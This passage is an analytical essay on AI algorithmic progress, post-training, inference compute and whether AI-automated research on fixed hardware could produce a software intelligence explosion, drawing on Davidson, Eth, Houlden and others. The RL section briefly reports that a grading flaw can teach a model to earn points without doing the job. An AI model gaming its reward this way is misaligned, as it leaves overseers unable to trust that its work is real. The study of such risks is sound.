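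Growing compute can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, using more compute each time. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. Its efficiency doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer if, as the MIT paper assumes, mixture of experts always improves efficiency by a factor of 2.

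That assumption may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. If either is right, the scale-dependent share is larger than 88 per cent. Other improvements help less as compute grows. One study found that filtering out poor training text helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

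Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of the problem. Researchers usually treat capability as proportional to effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. The alternative in the paper's appendix is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

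where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold raises it to 10,000, but improving them further does nothing until T grows. Real algorithms probably don't hit such a hard limit, but a weaker version of it would still make progress on frozen hardware slow down.

### Davidson's reply

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependence makes rapid progress on fixed hardware less likely, but thinks the effect is probably small. The bias is larger when the baseline is older. A comparison with LSTMs includes everything the Transformer has gained from the growth in compute since 2017, but an AI company is more likely to compare this year's algorithms with last year's, which already include the Transformer.

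Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain on fixed hardware is 2.5-fold.

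The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers allow a harsher test, which assumes that all of a year's new methods depend on scale as much as the Transformer did relative to the LSTM. Tripling the new model's compute would then inflate the measured gain by a factor of about 1.5. A company's reported tenfold gain would be about 6.5-fold on fixed hardware, which is still fast progress.

This reply works for yearly comparisons inside a company, but not for public estimates that cover many years, such as the 22,000-fold gain. Davidson is guessing that companies make yearly comparisons, and asks them to publish the figures that would show whether they do.

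Yearly comparisons also can't show whether new methods would keep arriving if compute stopped growing. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new pool of methods worthwhile and easier to notice. Today, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. On frozen hardware, researchers would have only the current pool and would gradually use it up. But Forethought points out that the pools may differ in size, so a company that froze its hardware at a much higher level than today's might find more improvements than past experience suggests.

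### Small-scale methods under a limit

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past progress may also be a poor guide because of what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found methods for large training runs because they expected training runs to get larger. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only with compute they would never have, and they could not have tested them. If compute stayed limited, they might work on getting more from small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

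Developers with limited hardware have found useful methods before. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek, which had less hardware than its rivals but released algorithms that reached frontier performance without frontier compute. DeepSeek still trained large models, so its methods may not help small ones.

Work on GPT-2 is a better test, because programmers have kept trying to match its modest performance since OpenAI trained it in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training time had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. According to METR (2026), Parker Whitfill calculated a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, so newer chips don't explain the gain.

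Only part of that gain comes from needing less calculation, though most people would call all of it software. The number of operations fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining 17- to 26-fold came from programs that got more operations per second out of the same chips, for example by using shorter number formats and processing attention in blocks. This second kind of gain has a limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and that a number can't have fewer than one bit.

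Newer chips account for part of another well-known improvement, a 600-fold fall in the cost of training a model about as good as GPT-2. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy compared the original GPT-2 with a model trained using nanochat, a small training program he wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026, the nanochat model did slightly better on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $73. RepoPilot lists a training time of 1.65 hours for nanochat by the middle of March.

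*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Programs that use the chips better | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

The author based the hardware figure on the trend in chip prices and guessed the other figures. If the guesses are about right, software cut the cost 100-fold, but better data contributed more than better learning algorithms.

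### The speedrun records

Every contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun uses eight H100 chips, so hardware can't explain the faster times. Contestants train a model to match the loss of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

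Nearly all of that speedup came early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near that level until July. In June 2026 it stood at 77.34 seconds, according to a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). The time fell 15-fold in the first eight months but only 2.3-fold in the next seventeen, a rate of about 1.8-fold a year for the later period.

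METR's classification of the records helps explain the slowdown. Contestants began with a fairly plain program and improved it with methods that other researchers had already published. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Invented ideas became more common later, making up a third of the records after the first twenty, but each usually saved little time.

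The speedrun gives Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion some support. Programmers who couldn't add hardware kept finding improvements, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted one of them, a new optimiser called Muon. But new ideas accounted for only about 14 per cent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, and the contestants borrowed most of the rest from a field whose compute was growing quickly. A world with fixed hardware would have fewer such ideas to borrow. It might also have thousands of professional researchers working on small-scale methods, compared with the speedrun's 36 contributors, so the contest may understate what they could find.

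### The compute used in searching

Public records leave out failed attempts, and therefore much of the compute needed to discover a method. For instance, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that cut the speedrun record by 0.6 seconds.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one such search, in which AI agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result cut the number of steps by 2 per cent, from 2,990 to 2,930.

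An average run in that search took 1.4 chip-hours. If a normal training run takes about as long, somebody would have to train the model another 500,000 times before the 2 per cent saving equalled the computing time used by the search. A single run of 700,000 chip-hours would save as much, provided the method worked equally well at that scale. Small experiments can therefore be worthwhile for a company with large training runs, but not for somebody who only wants a better small model.

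Searching for better algorithms also has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues report, based on interviews with speedrun contributors, that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

Large companies use most of their research compute for this kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

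Scale-dependent methods take more compute to find than other methods, because a small test can miss them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that some may even make small models worse. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises the same problem for automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

Suppose a company has 10^23 operations for experiments. It can run a thousand tests of 10^20 operations each or ten tests of 10^22. By the MIT formulas, Chinchilla scaling would look about 1.2 times as efficient as the older rule in a small test and about 3.4 times as efficient in a large one. Careful tuning of the older method might hide the smaller difference, but with large tests the company could try only ten ideas. Without more hardware, it could run more large tests only by running fewer small ones or by taking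 compute from its customers and main training runs.

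## Improving a model after its first training

An AI company can get a better model by changing one that has finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, instead of training a new one from scratch. This is the closest existing case to improving an emulation, because engineers start with an existing mind and change a copy of it.

After a model's first training, developers can train it further, let it work longer on each question, combine it with other programs, or edit its weights and layers directly.

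### Learning from right and wrong answers

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a maths problem, it may write a solution or more problems, since textbooks contain both. Developers usually train it first on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and a program or another model grades them.

In one common method, the model writes several solutions, say eight, to the same problem. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checking program gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct solution scores about 1.7 standard deviations above the average and a wrong one about 0.6 below. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more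 likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It repeats this for many thousands of problems.

The number of weights stays the same, so each token takes as much computation as before. RL changes how often the model uses the methods available to it. If its solutions are correct more often when it double-checks the arithmetic, it starts to double-check more often, although nobody wrote a rule for it. But if all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

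RL also gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, a text of 10,000 tokens gives the model about 10,000 corrections, one for each prediction. In RL, a solution of the same length may receive a single score. Some methods add a second network, called a critic, that estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods with and without a critic in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic was worth its extra computation when compute was scarce. With a large compute budget, the method without a critic could do as well using less training compute, so the choice of method depends partly on the hardware available.

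RL can also strengthen bad habits, because it reinforces whatever earns points. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, sets of tasks with their own grading. A grading mistake in even one can teach a model to earn points without doing the job. The gains may also be uneven. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in maths and programming may not extend to work whose quality is harder to check.

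### Reasoning for longer

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. To multiply 47 by 86 without writing anything down, it has to finish the whole calculation in the passes that produce the answer. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add them to get 4,042. Each written token feeds into the later passes, so the text, which researchers call a chain of thought, serves as scratch paper.

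A longer chain of thought helps only if the model uses it well, which RL can train it to do. In an early comparison on maths problems, a reasoning model did moderately better than the model it came from when both used the same number of tokens, and much better when it used about 30 times as many. RL had made the extra length useful, but the extra computation produced most of the gain.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

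In December 2026, Kaplan compared models that had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
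| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-4.5 had increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten and that OpenAI quietly retired it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

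Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since Kaplan was objecting to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development by pretraining loss. But Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern. GPT-4o scores 128.8, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, while the three Claude Sonnets score 130.0, 134.3 and 141.8. The best models without this kind of reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year. At that rate, the 18-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken about three years, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

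The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the gain. Equal loss suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-4o and o3 were built from similar pretrained models. Loss also doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning at length, because a chain of thought does not lower a model's perplexity, according to OpenAI's statement in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A gap in scores at equal loss therefore reflects both new weights and more computation per question.

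DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company said which pretrained model they share. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, and which scores 139.7. Further post-training raised R1's score to 142.0 by May 2025. DeepSeek did not repeat the pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the gain of about nine points.

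In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that pace (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75 per cent) came from something other than better text prediction. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

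The half of the progress not associated with better prediction can have causes other than RL, since later models may also reason for longer or learn from the output of stronger ones. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the largest companies' closed models. The other half is associated with better prediction, which fits Pachocki's view that later methods mostly use what pretraining has produced.

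### What the gain costs in compute

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, nearly all of them for pretraining. Making R1 from the base model took about 147,000 more hours, or 5 per cent as much. These totals leave out much of the earlier research and many failed experiments, but they show that reinforcement learning could bring a large gain with little additional computing.

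RL was cheap partly because companies had done so little of it. In OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, the score on a competition maths test rises from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. While RL costs a hundredth as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much of it raises the total cost of training by about 9 per cent. Once the two stages cost the same, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending as much on RL as on pretraining.

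Longer reasoning takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. Suppose a model uses 10^11 parameters for each token and was trained on 10^13 tokens. By the usual formula, its pretraining took 6 × 10^24 operations. Producing a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning add 2 × 10^15 operations to each question. After 3 billion questions, the extra reasoning has used as much compute as pretraining. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that number in a month.

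The move from GPT-4o to o3 was a software improvement that needs a lot of hardware to deliver its full benefit. An owner with a fixed number of chips could still make the change, but the improved model would answer fewer questions a day. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also counts reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data among the reasons AI research still needs so much compute.

### Tools, memory and surrounding programs

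Engineers can give a model new abilities without changing its weights. They write a program that scans the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as a sum to calculate or a web page to fetch. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a model hundreds of tokens, any of which could be wrong, but using a calculator takes one request, and the calculator does not make arithmetic mistakes.

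A surrounding program can also supply memory. A model's weights don't change while it works, so it retains nothing from a conversation once the text is gone. The program can save the model's notes in a file and add the relevant ones to its input later. This memory is crude, since the model has to reread the notes each time, and a note that leaves out the important detail is useless.

A scaffold is the set of instructions, tools and loops around a model. A scaffold for programming might have the model write code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Checks like these matter most in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. If tests allow the model to catch and repair half of its mistakes, that rises to 61 per cent, and if it repairs nine tenths of them, to 90 per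 cent.

In 2024 researchers at Princeton tested how much a scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo fix real bugs from open-source software. The model fixed about 1 per cent of the bugs when it was shown some relevant files and asked for a fix in one go. It fixed 12.5 per cent with SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it search the files, edit them and run the code. Each attempt with SWE-agent cost about twelve times as much, because the model read and wrote far more text. A scaffold, like longer reasoning, is a software improvement that works partly by giving the model more computation.

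### Editing weights and activity directly

Reinforcement learning changes a model through many small corrections, without anyone choosing the value of any particular weight. Engineers can also make a specific change in one step, as an experimenter might adjust the firing thresholds of neurons in an emulation.

One way to improve a pretrained model is to merge copies of it that were trained further on different subjects. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained model, 0.56 in a copy trained further on maths and 0.48 in a copy trained further on law. Averaging the copies gives 0.52. Doing this for every weight often produces a model with some of both copies' skills, because both copies' weights have stayed close to the original's. Averaging fails for two models that started from different random weights, because the same neuron has unrelated functions in each.

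The Chinese company Moonshot tried merging in January 2025 while working on Kimi k1.5. It averaged the weights of a version that reasoned at length and one that answered briefly. The merged model used fewer tokens without any further training, but it was less accurate than the version that reasoned at length, and RL aimed at shorter answers gave a better compromise between accuracy and length. Hanson doubted that anyone could easily merge copies of an emulation after they had learned different jobs. Merging copies of an AI model is easy and often useful, though the result usually loses part of what each copy had learned.

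Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activity inside the model while it runs. At any layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, h. To steer a model away from flattery, researchers record h while it flatters and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v. They then replace h with

h − αv,

where α sets the strength. The extra calculation is tiny, so steering comes closer than most methods to improving a model with no additional hardware.

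In 2025 Anthropic researchers reduced flattery, made-up facts and malice in two small open models with this method, but strong steering also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge. They did less damage by adding the unwanted trait's direction during training and removing it afterwards, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait. Steering is stronger evidence that engineers can adjust a model's character than that they can improve its abilities.

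A third kind of edit runs some layers more than once. The programmer David Noel Ng altered a model with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers so that it ran seven of its middle layers twice, without changing any weights. In 2024 the altered model reached the top of a public ranking of downloadable models. It improved most at multi-step reasoning and maths, and got slightly worse at following instructions. The repeated layers add about 9 per cent to the computation for each token.

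Repeating layers works more reliably if the model was trained to do it. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that could run the same block of layers any number of times before producing a token. Its score on elementary science questions levelled off after a few passes, while its score on grade-school maths problems kept improving with more. Extra passes required no more memory for the model's weights, but each took as much computation as the one before.

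### The effort setting

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it improves performance without changing the weights or chips, but it uses more inference compute.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it at all four effort settings. On the firm's combined score from several benchmarks, GPT-5 got 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high. Moving from minimal to low effort produced 20 of the 24 points gained between minimal and high, while high effort used about 23 times as many tokens as minimal.

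The point where the curve flattens depends on the difficulty of the test. In a chart OpenAI published for o1, the score on a competition maths test rose from about 20 to 80 per cent as inference compute increased a hundredfold, in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Such a curve must eventually flatten, because a score can't go above 100 per cent. Some models level off well below that.

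A simple example produces much the same shape. Suppose a test has 50 problems that a model solves in half its attempts, 30 that it solves in one attempt out of 50, and 20 that it cannot solve. If the model can recognise a correct answer, its expected score depends on the number of attempts as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 76 |
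| 1,000 | 80 |

The first tenfold increase brings about 30 points and the third brings 4. Beyond that, only a better model can raise the score.

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more compute on each question, partly by making several attempts in parallel. Epoch AI's index shows how much better they perform than the standard versions.

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
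| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Each of these gains is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but all five are positive and the later ones are larger. The best models have been improving by about 14 points a year, so the gain from the Pro version of GPT-5.5 equals two or three months of ordinary progress. If the trend is real, newer models make better use of extra compute than older ones did, and software improvements have moved the point at which more effort stops helping.

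## Self-improvement on fixed hardware

Human researchers have directed most of the work behind today's AI software, with more chips to use each year. If AI could do the research itself, its software might keep improving without more chips. A software intelligence explosion would occur if each improvement helped the AI find the next one sooner while the hardware stayed the same.

### Early and late software

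Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge all expected cheap hardware to lead to human-level AI. According to Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, all three reasoned that computing power greater than a brain's would become cheap within a few decades and that programmers would probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

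The programming could also take much longer, and hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) concludes from this that an early singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

Suppose the first human-level program needs a computer that costs $100 million. A second copy costs another $100 million, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make chips and people buy them. If programmers take twenty years longer to write the same program, and computing power per dollar grows 50% a year, a suitable computer will cost about $30,000. Someone with $100 million could then run about 3,300 copies on the first day. This is the hardware overhang that Sotala described, and it grows the longer the software takes.

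Training a modern AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so AI has an overhang even when the software arrives as early as the hardware allows. Training a model with 10^11 parameters might take 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 7 × 10^17 operations a second for 100 days. A copy that writes ten tokens a second needs 2 × 10^12 operations a second, so the same chips could then run about 350,000 copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also estimates hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to millions within a few years.

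The overhang shrinks if each copy has to reason at length. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how AI research could speed up or slow down. One AI researcher takes two months to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the second takes a month and a half and the doublings keep getting shorter, so any number of them would fit into eight months.

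The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let A be software efficiency and R the cumulative amount of research, and suppose that

A = R^r.

The exponent r is the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, its speed is proportional to A, so it works twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

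2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

This is less than 1 if r is greater than 1.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 110-fold gain in the first year |
| 1 | 1 | About 4,100-fold gain in the first year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | All doublings finish within about nine months |
| 3 | 0.63 | All doublings finish within about three months |

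In the last two rows, the equation gives infinite efficiency in a finite time, as Solomonoff's equations did. No real program can improve without limit on a given machine, so r has to fall eventually. Even with r below 1, early progress can be fast. At 0.8, efficiency would rise about 110-fold in the first year, then about 8-fold in the second.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from fields where humans did the research, by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90 per cent interval of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (the mathematics behind production planning), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data, and 3.5 for logic-puzzle solvers. After allowing for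 post-training and new capabilities, they put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware had grown throughout the period the data cover.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a median of 1.2. They started from image recognition and made five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
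|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Rough guess | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new methods for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is meant to allow for algorithms that depend on scale. It comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. One analysis, which included the benefit of growing hardware, found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. The other held capability fixed and found that it doubled every 16 months.

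The median of 1.2 is only slightly above the turning point. Leaving out only the factor of two for capability would reduce it to about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Leaving out only the factor of 9/16 would raise it to about 2.1. The factor of two is a compromise between 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of how productivity varies between people. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and gave about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

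### How fast and how far

Automation would give AI research an initial boost whatever the value of r. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect it to make software progress only about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and they all share the same chips for experiments.

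The same problems make any later acceleration gentler than in the simple calculation. In their median case, twice as many AI researchers work only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. The turning point is still r = 1, but the length of each doubling relative to the last is now

2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)).

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times under the simple formula. Assuming software had been doubling every three months, an eightfold boost would make the first doubling last 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, all the doublings together would take about eleven months, compared with three and a half under the simple formula.

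Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best possible for the hardware. They estimate this ceiling by comparing AI with the brain. The first AI able to automate AI research might take 10^28 operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24. Allowing for errors in both figures, they put human learning at 100 to a million times as efficient as that AI's training.

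Human learning is probably not the limit either. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years. The Chinchilla rule for language models would call for about 20 pieces per synapse. If that rule applied to brains, a smaller network with much more data could learn as well with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden add guesses about better teaching material, better learning rules and direct communication between copies, which raise the limit by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10. The total distance is 6 to 16 factors of ten.

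This is far beyond anything in the historical record. The 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time is less than a factor of 1,000, although it measures the time needed to reach an old capability rather than what a fixed budget can achieve. The brain comparison makes it unlikely that AI software would run out of improvements just as it matched human researchers, but AI might not find those improvements quickly, and a brain's efficiency might not carry over to computer chips.

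The ceiling also limits how long progress can accelerate. If r starts at 1.2 and falls linearly to zero at the ceiling, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With the median ceiling of 11 factors of ten, progress would accelerate for less than two of them and slow down over the rest.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found a 57 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from hardware and software together. They credit software with half of that, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of its usual progress to equal three such years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

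### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If hardware stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula that gives thinking L and experimental compute E equal weight is

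research = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much research grows when only the amount of thinking increases.

| σ | 10 times as much thinking | 900 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 30-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 240-fold |

If σ is 0.5, more thinking can at most double the pace, and a software intelligence explosion soon stops. Davidson and Houlden assumed that σ is 1.

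In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily thinking and compute can replace each other in AI research. They used data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix changed as the prices of the two changed. Their basic estimate was that the two can replace each other fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found that researchers need both together. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

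The disagreement is therefore largely about how big an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that took less than a thousandth as much compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could remove bugs before a run starts and end it once the result is clear. Other work, such as writing better scaffolds, needs few large experiments.

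Davidson and Houlden add that companies haven't been able to run more experiments at the size of their largest models as their compute grew, because the models grew too. Software improved anyway, so a shortage of such experiments can't stop all progress. But this doesn't show that a thousand times as many researchers could improve software much faster with the same few experiments. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their own work would be only 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the compute. None of those researchers had worked under the conditions in question, with vastly more colleagues and no new chips.

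Training takes time as well as chips. If every new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, software can't double every few days by producing new generations. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model. They could also rely more on post-training, which cost DeepSeek little for R1. So training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided each run can be shorter than the last.

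### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect lasting acceleration. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that predicting it is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas usually get harder to find. By the 2010s, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress also tends to stall at whichever step is hardest to improve. In fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

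The value of r already reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find, so r can be above 1 even when they do. In Thorstad's own example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That is nearly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers, which puts r well above 1. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips.

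Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to meet. Estimates of r for fixed hardware range from a low of 0.4 or 0.5 to a high of 2 or 3.6, so they allow both acceleration and slowdown. They are also based on human research done while hardware was growing, and the adjustments for fixed hardware are mostly guesses. The growth assumption now has some support, but not enough to show that it is true.

The point about linear gains agrees with the *Rosetta Stone* index, on which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points. Acceleration is still possible if each extra point makes AI research a fixed percentage faster, because these speedups would compound, and so the size of that percentage matters.

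### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues built their main model around this percentage. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and the research produces better algorithms. With compute held constant, the loop sustains its own acceleration if

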